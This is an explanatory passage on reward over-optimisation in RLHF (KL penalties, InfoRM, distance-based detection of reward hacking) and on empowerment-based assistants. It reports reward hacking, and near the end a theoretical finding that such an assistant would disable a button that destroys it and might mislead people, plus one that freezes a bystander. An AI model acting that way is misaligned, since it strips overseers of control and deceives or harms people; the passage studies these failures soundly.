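In this model, the true reward levels off as K grows but need not fall. The proof uses a reward model that scores each response by its average true reward given the comparisons, like the assistant that shrank its unreliable scores. On average, optimising such a score gives exactly the true reward it predicts. A fall in the true reward is therefore a sign that the reward model is badly calibrated, as well as trained on too little data.

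Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter reward model standing in for people. They trained smaller reward models on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons and used them to pick the best of up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. For the smallest reward model, √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the best achievable reward, ln M explained 99.0%, and M itself explained 57%. The first two fit almost equally well, although √(ln M) fit better for the larger reward models when the labels had no noise. Extra comparisons clearly brought rapidly diminishing returns, at least when a simulated rater judged the results and the system selected from existing responses instead of being trained further.

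A divergence from the starting model that is safe for one model may be unsafe for another. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) tested replacing the KL penalty with an entropy bonus, which amounts to using a uniform reference instead of the starting model. In the 1-billion and 6.9-billion-parameter versions of the language model Pythia, divergence from the starting model grew steadily without an immediate collapse. In the 2.8-billion version, similar divergences came with severe over-optimisation. Training with a well-tuned KL penalty remained stable.

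### The information bottleneck

A KL penalty leaves the reward model's errors in place. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried to remove some of them in *InfoRM*. They argue that many errors come from features that happen to accompany the preferred responses, such as length. Raters often like detailed answers, so a reward model may learn to favour long ones, and the chatbot then learns to write needlessly long answers.

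Their remedy uses the information bottleneck, a method that Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek proposed in 2000. Let X be the responses, Y the rater's preference between them, and S a compressed description of X from which the model calculates the reward. Training aims to maximise

I(S;Y) − λ I(X;S|Y)

The first term measures how much information the description contains about the preference. Since S depends only on X, the second information term equals I(X;S) − I(S;Y), which is the rest of the information that the description contains about the responses.

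Neither quantity can be calculated directly for text, so Miao and colleagues optimise a bound. For each response, the network produces a mean m and a standard deviation s for every coordinate of the description. It draws a random point from that normal distribution, and a smaller network turns the point into a reward. The training loss is the usual Bradley–Terry loss plus λ times the KL divergence of each response's distribution from a standard normal, which for one coordinate is

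½(m² + s² − 1 − ln s²)

A coordinate with m = 0 and s = 1 has no penalty but is pure noise. One with m = 2 and s = 0.5 carries information about the response and has a divergence of 2.3 nats. Training therefore keeps a feature only if it improves predictions of people's preferences enough to outweigh its penalty.

In simulations, a 7-billion-parameter reward model supplied labels in place of people, and the researchers reversed a quarter of them. The true reward of the chatbot trained with a standard reward model fell late in training, while that of the chatbot trained with InfoRM kept rising. The researchers then trained the chatbot Vicuna-7B on real human comparisons and asked GPT-4 to compare the resulting responses, showing it each pair in both orders. On prompts asking for help, InfoRM won 49% of comparisons against a standard reward model with a tuned KL penalty and lost 19.5%; the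 rest were ties. Against an average over several reward models, it won 43% and lost 24%.

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, extended the tests to four other language models and added a second penalty. They had noticed that hacked responses lay far from the starting model's responses in the compressed space. They measure this with the Mahalanobis distance, which counts how far a point is from the average in each direction relative to the usual spread in that direction:

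d = √((s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ))

Here s is the response's compressed description, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the starting model's descriptions. The new penalty subtracts a multiple of d from the reward. The table gives wins and losses, as percentages, against a standard reward model with a KL penalty:

| Model | InfoRM, helpfulness | InfoRM, harmlessness | InfoRM with distance penalty, helpfulness | InfoRM with distance penalty, harmlessness |
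|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 64–10 | 35–28 | 66–10 | 43–16 |
| Mistral-7B | 71–9 | 38–33 | 76–9 | 45–20 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62–15 | 30–38 | 65–11 | 34–27 |
| Llama3-8B | 63–12 | 25–27 | 71–7 | 42–19 |

Without the distance penalty, InfoRM lost to the ordinary KL penalty on harmlessness for Qwen2.5 and was slightly behind for Llama3, so filtering the reward did not remove the need to limit optimisation. The distance penalty was only modestly better on harmlessness than a KL penalty applied to InfoRM, by 32% to 26% for Llama3.

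InfoRM also predicted preferences more accurately on new kinds of data. On RewardBench, a standard test, accuracy rose by 1.2 to 3.8 percentage points across the four models. On data like its training set, InfoRM was about as accurate as a standard reward model.

The distance can also help detect reward hacking. Miao and colleagues count the share of responses so far from the average that a normal distribution would produce them less than 1% of the time. This share stayed low early in training and jumped when hacking began. Outliers in a standard reward model's internal space did not reliably indicate hacking.

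GPT-4 labelled responses as hacked based on excessive caution, irrelevance and repetition, and it also judged the final comparisons. Both steps would therefore miss a hack that GPT-4 does not detect. The distance is measured from the old model's typical responses, so an unusual response that people would love could also be flagged as a hack.

### What the bottleneck discards

The bottleneck keeps what predicts raters' choices, so it may omit something people care about. For example, the rule on page nine makes a ticket 5 points worse, but travellers choose the better ticket only 52.5% of the time because they rarely notice the rule. A scenic view is worth only 1 point, but travellers choose the ticket that has one 73% of the time.

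Suppose each feature distinguishes the two tickets in half of all comparisons. Knowing about the view improves the average log-likelihood of the answers by 0.055 nats, and knowing about the rule improves it by 0.0006 nats. Recording either feature for both tickets takes 2 ln 2 ≈ 1.39 nats. With λ = 0.01, the penalty for each feature is 0.014, so the bottleneck keeps the view and discards the rule, although the rule matters five times as much to the traveller.

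A standard reward model would at least have given the rule a small weight in the right direction. Once the bottleneck has discarded the rule, the data processing inequality implies that nothing calculated from the compressed description can recover it. The distance penalty would not help either, because two tickets that differ only in the rule would have the same description and therefore the same distance.

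## Empowerment as a substitute for knowing the goal

The methods described so far learn what a person wants and try to limit the harm from getting it wrong. An assistant might instead help people without learning their goals. In 2005, Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv defined an agent's empowerment as the capacity of the channel from its actions to later states, and proposed it as a motive for agents that have no external reward. Other researchers have since trained assistants to increase the empowerment of the person they serve, because someone with more influence over what happens next should find it easier to reach any goal.

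### Counting open doors

The empowerment of a person in state s, looking n steps ahead, is

Emp(s) = max over p(a₁,…,aₙ) of I(a₁,…,aₙ; sₙ)

where a₁ to aₙ are the person's next n actions and sₙ is the state that follows. The random choice of actions in this formula is only a device for measuring the options, and the person does not have to act that way.

Suppose a person stands in a hall with doors to a kitchen, a study and a bedroom. In one step they can stay or go through a door, so they can end up in any of four rooms, and their empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If someone locks the bedroom, trying its door has the same result as staying in the hall. Three outcomes remain, so their empowerment falls to log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. If the bedroom door instead sticks half the time, their empowerment is 1.70 bits.

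Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, describes empowerment as a combination of variety and control. Variety is the entropy of the outcomes, and lack of control is the entropy that remains once the actions are known. A lift that stops at one of four floors at random, whichever button the person presses, offers 2 bits of variety but no control, so the person's empowerment is zero.

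Computing a person's empowerment requires knowing which actions they can take and what those actions would lead to, but not a reward function or a rationality parameter. It therefore avoids the problem that different reward functions can explain the same behaviour.

### Clearing a path

*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) trains assistants with a reward that includes the person's empowerment. In one example, a robot operates four doors and a person wants to go through door C. A robot that tries to infer the goal might guess wrongly and open only door B, while one that maximises the person's empowerment opens both B and C. Opening A or D would not increase the person's empowerment, because A is too small for them and D leads to the same place as C.

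They tested the idea on a grid where heavy blocks trapped a simulated person, and the assistant could move the blocks but could not see the goal. They compared it with an assistant that inferred the goal from the person's movements, in 100 trials of each kind:

| Assistant | Success, person in a corner | Average steps | Success, person in the centre | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one of them right | 100% | 4.35 | 100% | 2.57 |
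| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 92% | 4.51 | 55% | 3.3 |
| Infers the goal, with every square a candidate | 90% | 4.35 | 50% | 2.27 |
| Maximises empowerment | 100% | 5.24 | 100% | 4.8 |

The averages count only successful trials. Goal inference failed when the assistant put a block on top of the real goal. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no new evidence, and neither moved again. The empowerment-maximising assistant always succeeded, but the person took up to twice as long as with an assistant that had the right candidate goals.

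Calculating empowerment is too slow for training with real people, so Du and colleagues also used a substitute, the variance of the final states after simulated random sequences of actions. This works only if noise is small and similar everywhere, since the random lift would have a high variance too. In a user study, people played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft with its thrusters. The assistant learned to keep the craft stable, and players landed successfully more often, although it did not outperform an assistant that knew the landing site.

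### Options people use

In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) replaced the maximum over action distributions with the person's actual behaviour. The result, which they call effective empowerment, is the mutual information between the person's current action and a later state, summed over time with a discount. It is easier to estimate because it needs only recordings of what people do.

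But effective empowerment can also fail to count available options. Mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of the actions, so a person who always goes to the kitchen has an effective empowerment of zero in the hall, and locking the other two doors would not change it.

Myers and colleagues also proved a link between effective empowerment and reward. Let J be the person's average total reward and E their effective empowerment. If the person follows the softmax rule and the discount factor is close enough to 1, then

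J ≥ (e/β) √E

The proof assumes that any state is reachable and that the reward function is drawn uniformly from all ways of dividing a fixed total among the states. The person is therefore as likely to care about one state as any other. The bound also weakens as β grows, even though a higher β means the person chooses more reliably and should do better.

They tested their method in the cooking game Overcooked, with a simulated player trained to imitate human play. In one cramped kitchen, the team scored 91 with the new assistant, 69 with an assistant that acted at random, 39 with one that inferred a reward function and 5 with Du and colleagues' method. The team also scored highest with the new assistant in the other two kitchens, by smaller margins. The experiments did not involve real people.

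Goals that close off options are a deeper problem. If the booking assistant buys a non-refundable ticket, it cuts the possible destinations from four to one and the traveller's empowerment from 2 bits to zero, so an assistant that values only open options has a reason to delay the purchase. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that can travel to fewer places on holiday after having a child, and they do not want assistants to stand in the way of such choices.

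### Code suggestions that stop early

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied empowerment to language models that suggest code as a programmer types. These assistants often start well but then make a decision that should be the programmer's. Their method trains the assistant to write the predictable text and stop where the programmer has a real choice.

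The justification is that a person's next piece of text cannot convey more information about the future program than its own entropy, so the programmer loses little influence if the assistant writes predictable, low-entropy text. To create training examples, the method takes existing programs and finds the longest continuation that a language model gives a probability above 2^(−η). With η = 0.32, the threshold is 80%. If the next four tokens have probabilities of 99%, 95%, 90% and 30%, the first three have a joint probability of 85% and all four have 25%, so the suggestion stops after three.

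Entropy is a rough approximation to empowerment, because it is only an upper limit on influence. For example, programmers' choices of variable names are hard to predict but have little effect on what the program does.

In simulations, a language model played the programmer and attempted 554 competitive programming problems. It solved more than twice as many with a small assistant trained this way as with the best alternative. The alternatives included assistants trained to write a fixed number of tokens.

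The researchers then ran a double-blind study with 18 people. Each person used the new assistant and an untrained one that wrote up to 20 tokens at a time, for 15 minutes each:

| | Trained for empowerment | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would rather use it | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Average length in characters | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Share accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
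| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

The preference was statistically significant (p = 0.015). But participants accepted about 17 suggestions each from the new assistant and about 21 from the other, so they seem to have valued fewer interruptions more than extra code. They also tried only one untrained alternative, so the study cannot separate the effect of stopping at decision points from that of shorter suggestions. The new assistant used η = 4, a threshold of 6%, because people in a pilot study had preferred it.

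### What a person's path reveals

Empowerment does not refer to goals, so it might not measure how well people can achieve them. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, compared it with two measures that do. Suppose that the person has one of N goals, each equally likely, and let G be the goal and ξ the trajectory that results when the person pursues it. Goal revelation is the mutual information between them, I(G;ξ), or how much an observer could learn about the goal by watching what happens. Individual power instead measures how likely the person would be to achieve each goal if they pursued it. It comes from Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*. If C(g) is that probability for goal g, with later success discounted, then

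power = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ, summing over goals

where ζ sets how strongly the measure favours reliable options.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues proved that these quantities form a chain:

B ≤ I(G;ξ) ≤ I(A→ξ) ≤ empowerment

where B is a floor calculated from individual power and I(A→ξ) is the directed information from the person's actions to the trajectory. Their version of empowerment counts whole trajectories, not just final states, and lets each action respond to what has happened so far.

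For example, a ticket machine might have one button for the coast and one for the hills, and a traveller is equally likely to want either. The traveller presses the right button, and the machine prints the right ticket 90% of the time and nothing otherwise. With ζ = 1, the traveller's individual power is log₂ 1.8 ≈ 0.85 bits.

An observer who guesses the goal from the ticket is right at least 90% of the time. By Fano's inequality, at most 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so the ticket must reveal at least B = 0.53 bits. In general, if no trajectory can satisfy two goals,

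B = log₂ N − h(Pₑ) − Pₑ log₂(N−1), where Pₑ = 1 − 2^power/N

and B is zero if Pₑ is above (N−1)/N, the error rate of a random guess. The actual revelation is 0.9 bits, because a printed ticket settles the question and a blank one gives no information.

The goal can affect the trajectory only through the person's actions, so revelation cannot exceed the directed information. The proof of this step uses a result of Massey's for channels with feedback, because later actions can respond to earlier outcomes and the ordinary data processing inequality does not cover that case. Empowerment is at least as large as the directed information because it is a maximum over action distributions, including the one the person follows.

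Suppose the machine also offers a choice between blue and green seats, and prints the colour on the ticket. Empowerment doubles to 1.8 bits. The directed information is also 1.8 bits if the traveller picks the colour at random, but stays at 0.9 bits if they always pick blue. Revelation is 0.9 bits in both cases, because the colour is unrelated to the goal.

### Useless switches and swapped buttons

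Each quantity in the chain is an upper bound on the one before it, so a high value does not guarantee that the previous one is also high. In one counterexample, a person has three steps to enter one of four rooms, each of which is a possible goal. There is also a board of seven switches that nobody cares about. The assistant can make either the doors or the switches work, but not both.

With the switches working, the person can flip any of the seven or wait at each step, which gives 8³ = 512 possible trajectories over three steps, or 9 bits of empowerment. With the doors working, the person can enter any of the four rooms at any of the three steps, or never enter one, which gives 13 trajectories, or 3.70 bits. An assistant that maximises empowerment therefore chooses the switches, which leaves every goal unreachable and goal revelation at zero. Counting only final states, as Klyubin and colleagues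 did, gives the same ranking, with 6 bits for the switches and 2.3 for the doors.

The designers could fix this by leaving the switches out of their description of the state. But they would then be deciding what people care about, which empowerment was supposed to make unnecessary. The proof that links effective empowerment to reward avoids the problem only by assuming that people are as likely to care about a switch as about a room.

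The other counterexample concerns goal revelation. Suppose someone rewires the ticket machine so that the coast button prints tickets to the hills and the hills button prints tickets to the coast. An observer who knows about the swap can still work out the goal from the ticket, so goal revelation stays at 0.9 bits. But a traveller who presses the button labelled with their destination now always gets the wrong ticket, so B falls to zero.

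The swap also leaves empowerment unchanged. This is reasonable if the traveller notices and starts pressing the other button, since they still have as much influence as before, but the counterexample assumes that they keep pressing the same one.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also compared the measures in 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with 50 states, five goals and eight actions. The person took one action, always the one most likely to achieve their goal. The chain held in all 50,000 states, with averages of 0.27 bits for B, 0.50 for revelation and 0.59 for empowerment. Within an environment, the state with the most empowerment also had the most revelation 57.8% of the time, and the state with the most revelation also had the highest B 41.8% of the time.

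The researchers compare this to a coin flip, but two unrelated rankings of 50 states would agree on the best one only 2% of the time. The disagreements were also usually small. On average, the best state by B ranked above 96% of states on revelation. But the simulation could not include either counterexample, because every outcome was a possible goal and nobody had swapped the buttons. Agreement could be much lower in an environment with many irrelevant options.

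The paper also gives a limit that developers could estimate from records of a system in use. Let p be the share of users who achieve the goal they pursued, and q the share who would do so if their goals had nothing to do with their behaviour. Then

I(G;ξ) ≥ p log₂(p/q) + (1−p) log₂[(1−p)/(1−q)]

If there are ten possible goals, users achieve theirs 80% of the time (p), and an average interaction satisfies two goals, then q is 20% and the system reveals at least 1.2 bits. To calculate this lower bound, developers need to know which goal each user was pursuing. They would also have to check that p is above q, because the bound is also positive when users do worse than chance. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues recommend using the bound only for monitoring, since training a system to raise it would corrupt the measurement.

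### Counting goals instead of rooms

Heitzig and Potham propose individual power as an objective for AI systems. Like empowerment, it does not require the assistant to know the person's goal. They derive its formula from axioms: relabelling goals or adding an unreachable one must not change a person's power, reliable options must count for more than uncertain ones, and the power from two independent activities must add up. The formula raises the probability of achieving each goal to the exponent ζ, and favouring reliable options requires ζ > 1. They suggest ζ = 2, so two doors that each open half the time together count for 2 × 0.5² = 0.5, half as much as one door that always opens.

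Unlike empowerment, this measure falls when people have more options than they can handle. Suppose a person follows the softmax rule and values the option they want at 1 and every other option at 0. With k options, they pick the right one with probability e^β/(e^β + k − 1), and power is highest when

k ≈ (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1)

With β = 2 and ζ = 2, this is about six options. An assistant that maximised empowerment would offer as many as possible.

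The measure also gives an assistant a reason to ask for confirmation. If a person gives the wrong command 10% of the time, and each step of delay reduces the value of success by 1%, asking once raises C from 0.89 to 0.96. Asking a second time would lower C slightly. The assistant must eventually obey, because otherwise the person could not achieve the goal.

These results depend on an accurate model of how people pursue goals. If the assistant assumes β = 2 but the person's true β is 1, the six options it offers give the person less power than a single option would. The assistant does not need to infer the goal, but it still needs to know how goals lead to behaviour, and it cannot determine this from observation alone.

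Calculating individual power also requires a list of goals. If the designers count each pattern of switches as a possible goal, individual power is 6 bits with the switches working and 2.3 bits with the doors working, so the assistant again chooses the switches. Heitzig and Potham require every state to satisfy at least one goal, but the designers must still decide how finely to divide the goals.

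Heitzig and Potham also found less welcome incentives in their model. The assistant usually lets people pause it but disables a button that would destroy it, because destruction would permanently end its help. It might also mislead people about how others will behave if accurate beliefs would make their goals harder to reach. The paper is theoretical and does not test the objective with real people.

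### Other people in the room

An assistant that increases one person's options may reduce someone else's. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, give the example of a scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager. They studied the problem on small grids where boxes blocked the way, with a user, a bystander and an assistant trained to help only the user. The table shows how often the bystander had less effective empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random, in 100 layouts of each kind:

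| What the assistant could do | Trained to maximise the user's empowerment | Trained to infer the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The two training methods differed significantly only in the last two rows. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference and learned to freeze the bystander. The other assistant calculated empowerment assuming that the bystander moved at random, so it already allowed for those movements.

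The comparison with a random assistant makes some of these cases look worse than they are. In one layout, the bystander started behind a box in a corner, and the assistant didn't move the box because doing so would not help the user. A random assistant sometimes moved the box by luck, but the bystander would have been just as stuck with no assistant.

Yang and colleagues also trained the assistant to maximise the sum of the two people's empowerment. In 106 layouts where the original assistant had reduced the bystander's empowerment, the new one increased it in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. The user's reward fell significantly.

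A simple sum also allows large gains for one person to outweigh another's losses. Heitzig and Potham instead combine the power Iₕ of each person h as

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξIₕ), summing over people

where ξ > 0 sets the aversion to inequality. Suppose two people have 2 bits each, and the assistant could change this to 1 bit for one and 4 bits for the other. The sum rises from 4 to 5 bits, but with ξ = 1 the combined measure falls from 1 to 0.83. With ξ = 2, if four people have 1 bit each, no gain to the other three can make up for taking away one person's last bit.

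Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that this protection may seem extreme but argue that the idea of minimal individual rights can justify it. The formula also gives almost no weight to further gains by a very powerful person. Designers still have to choose ξ and decide whose power to count.
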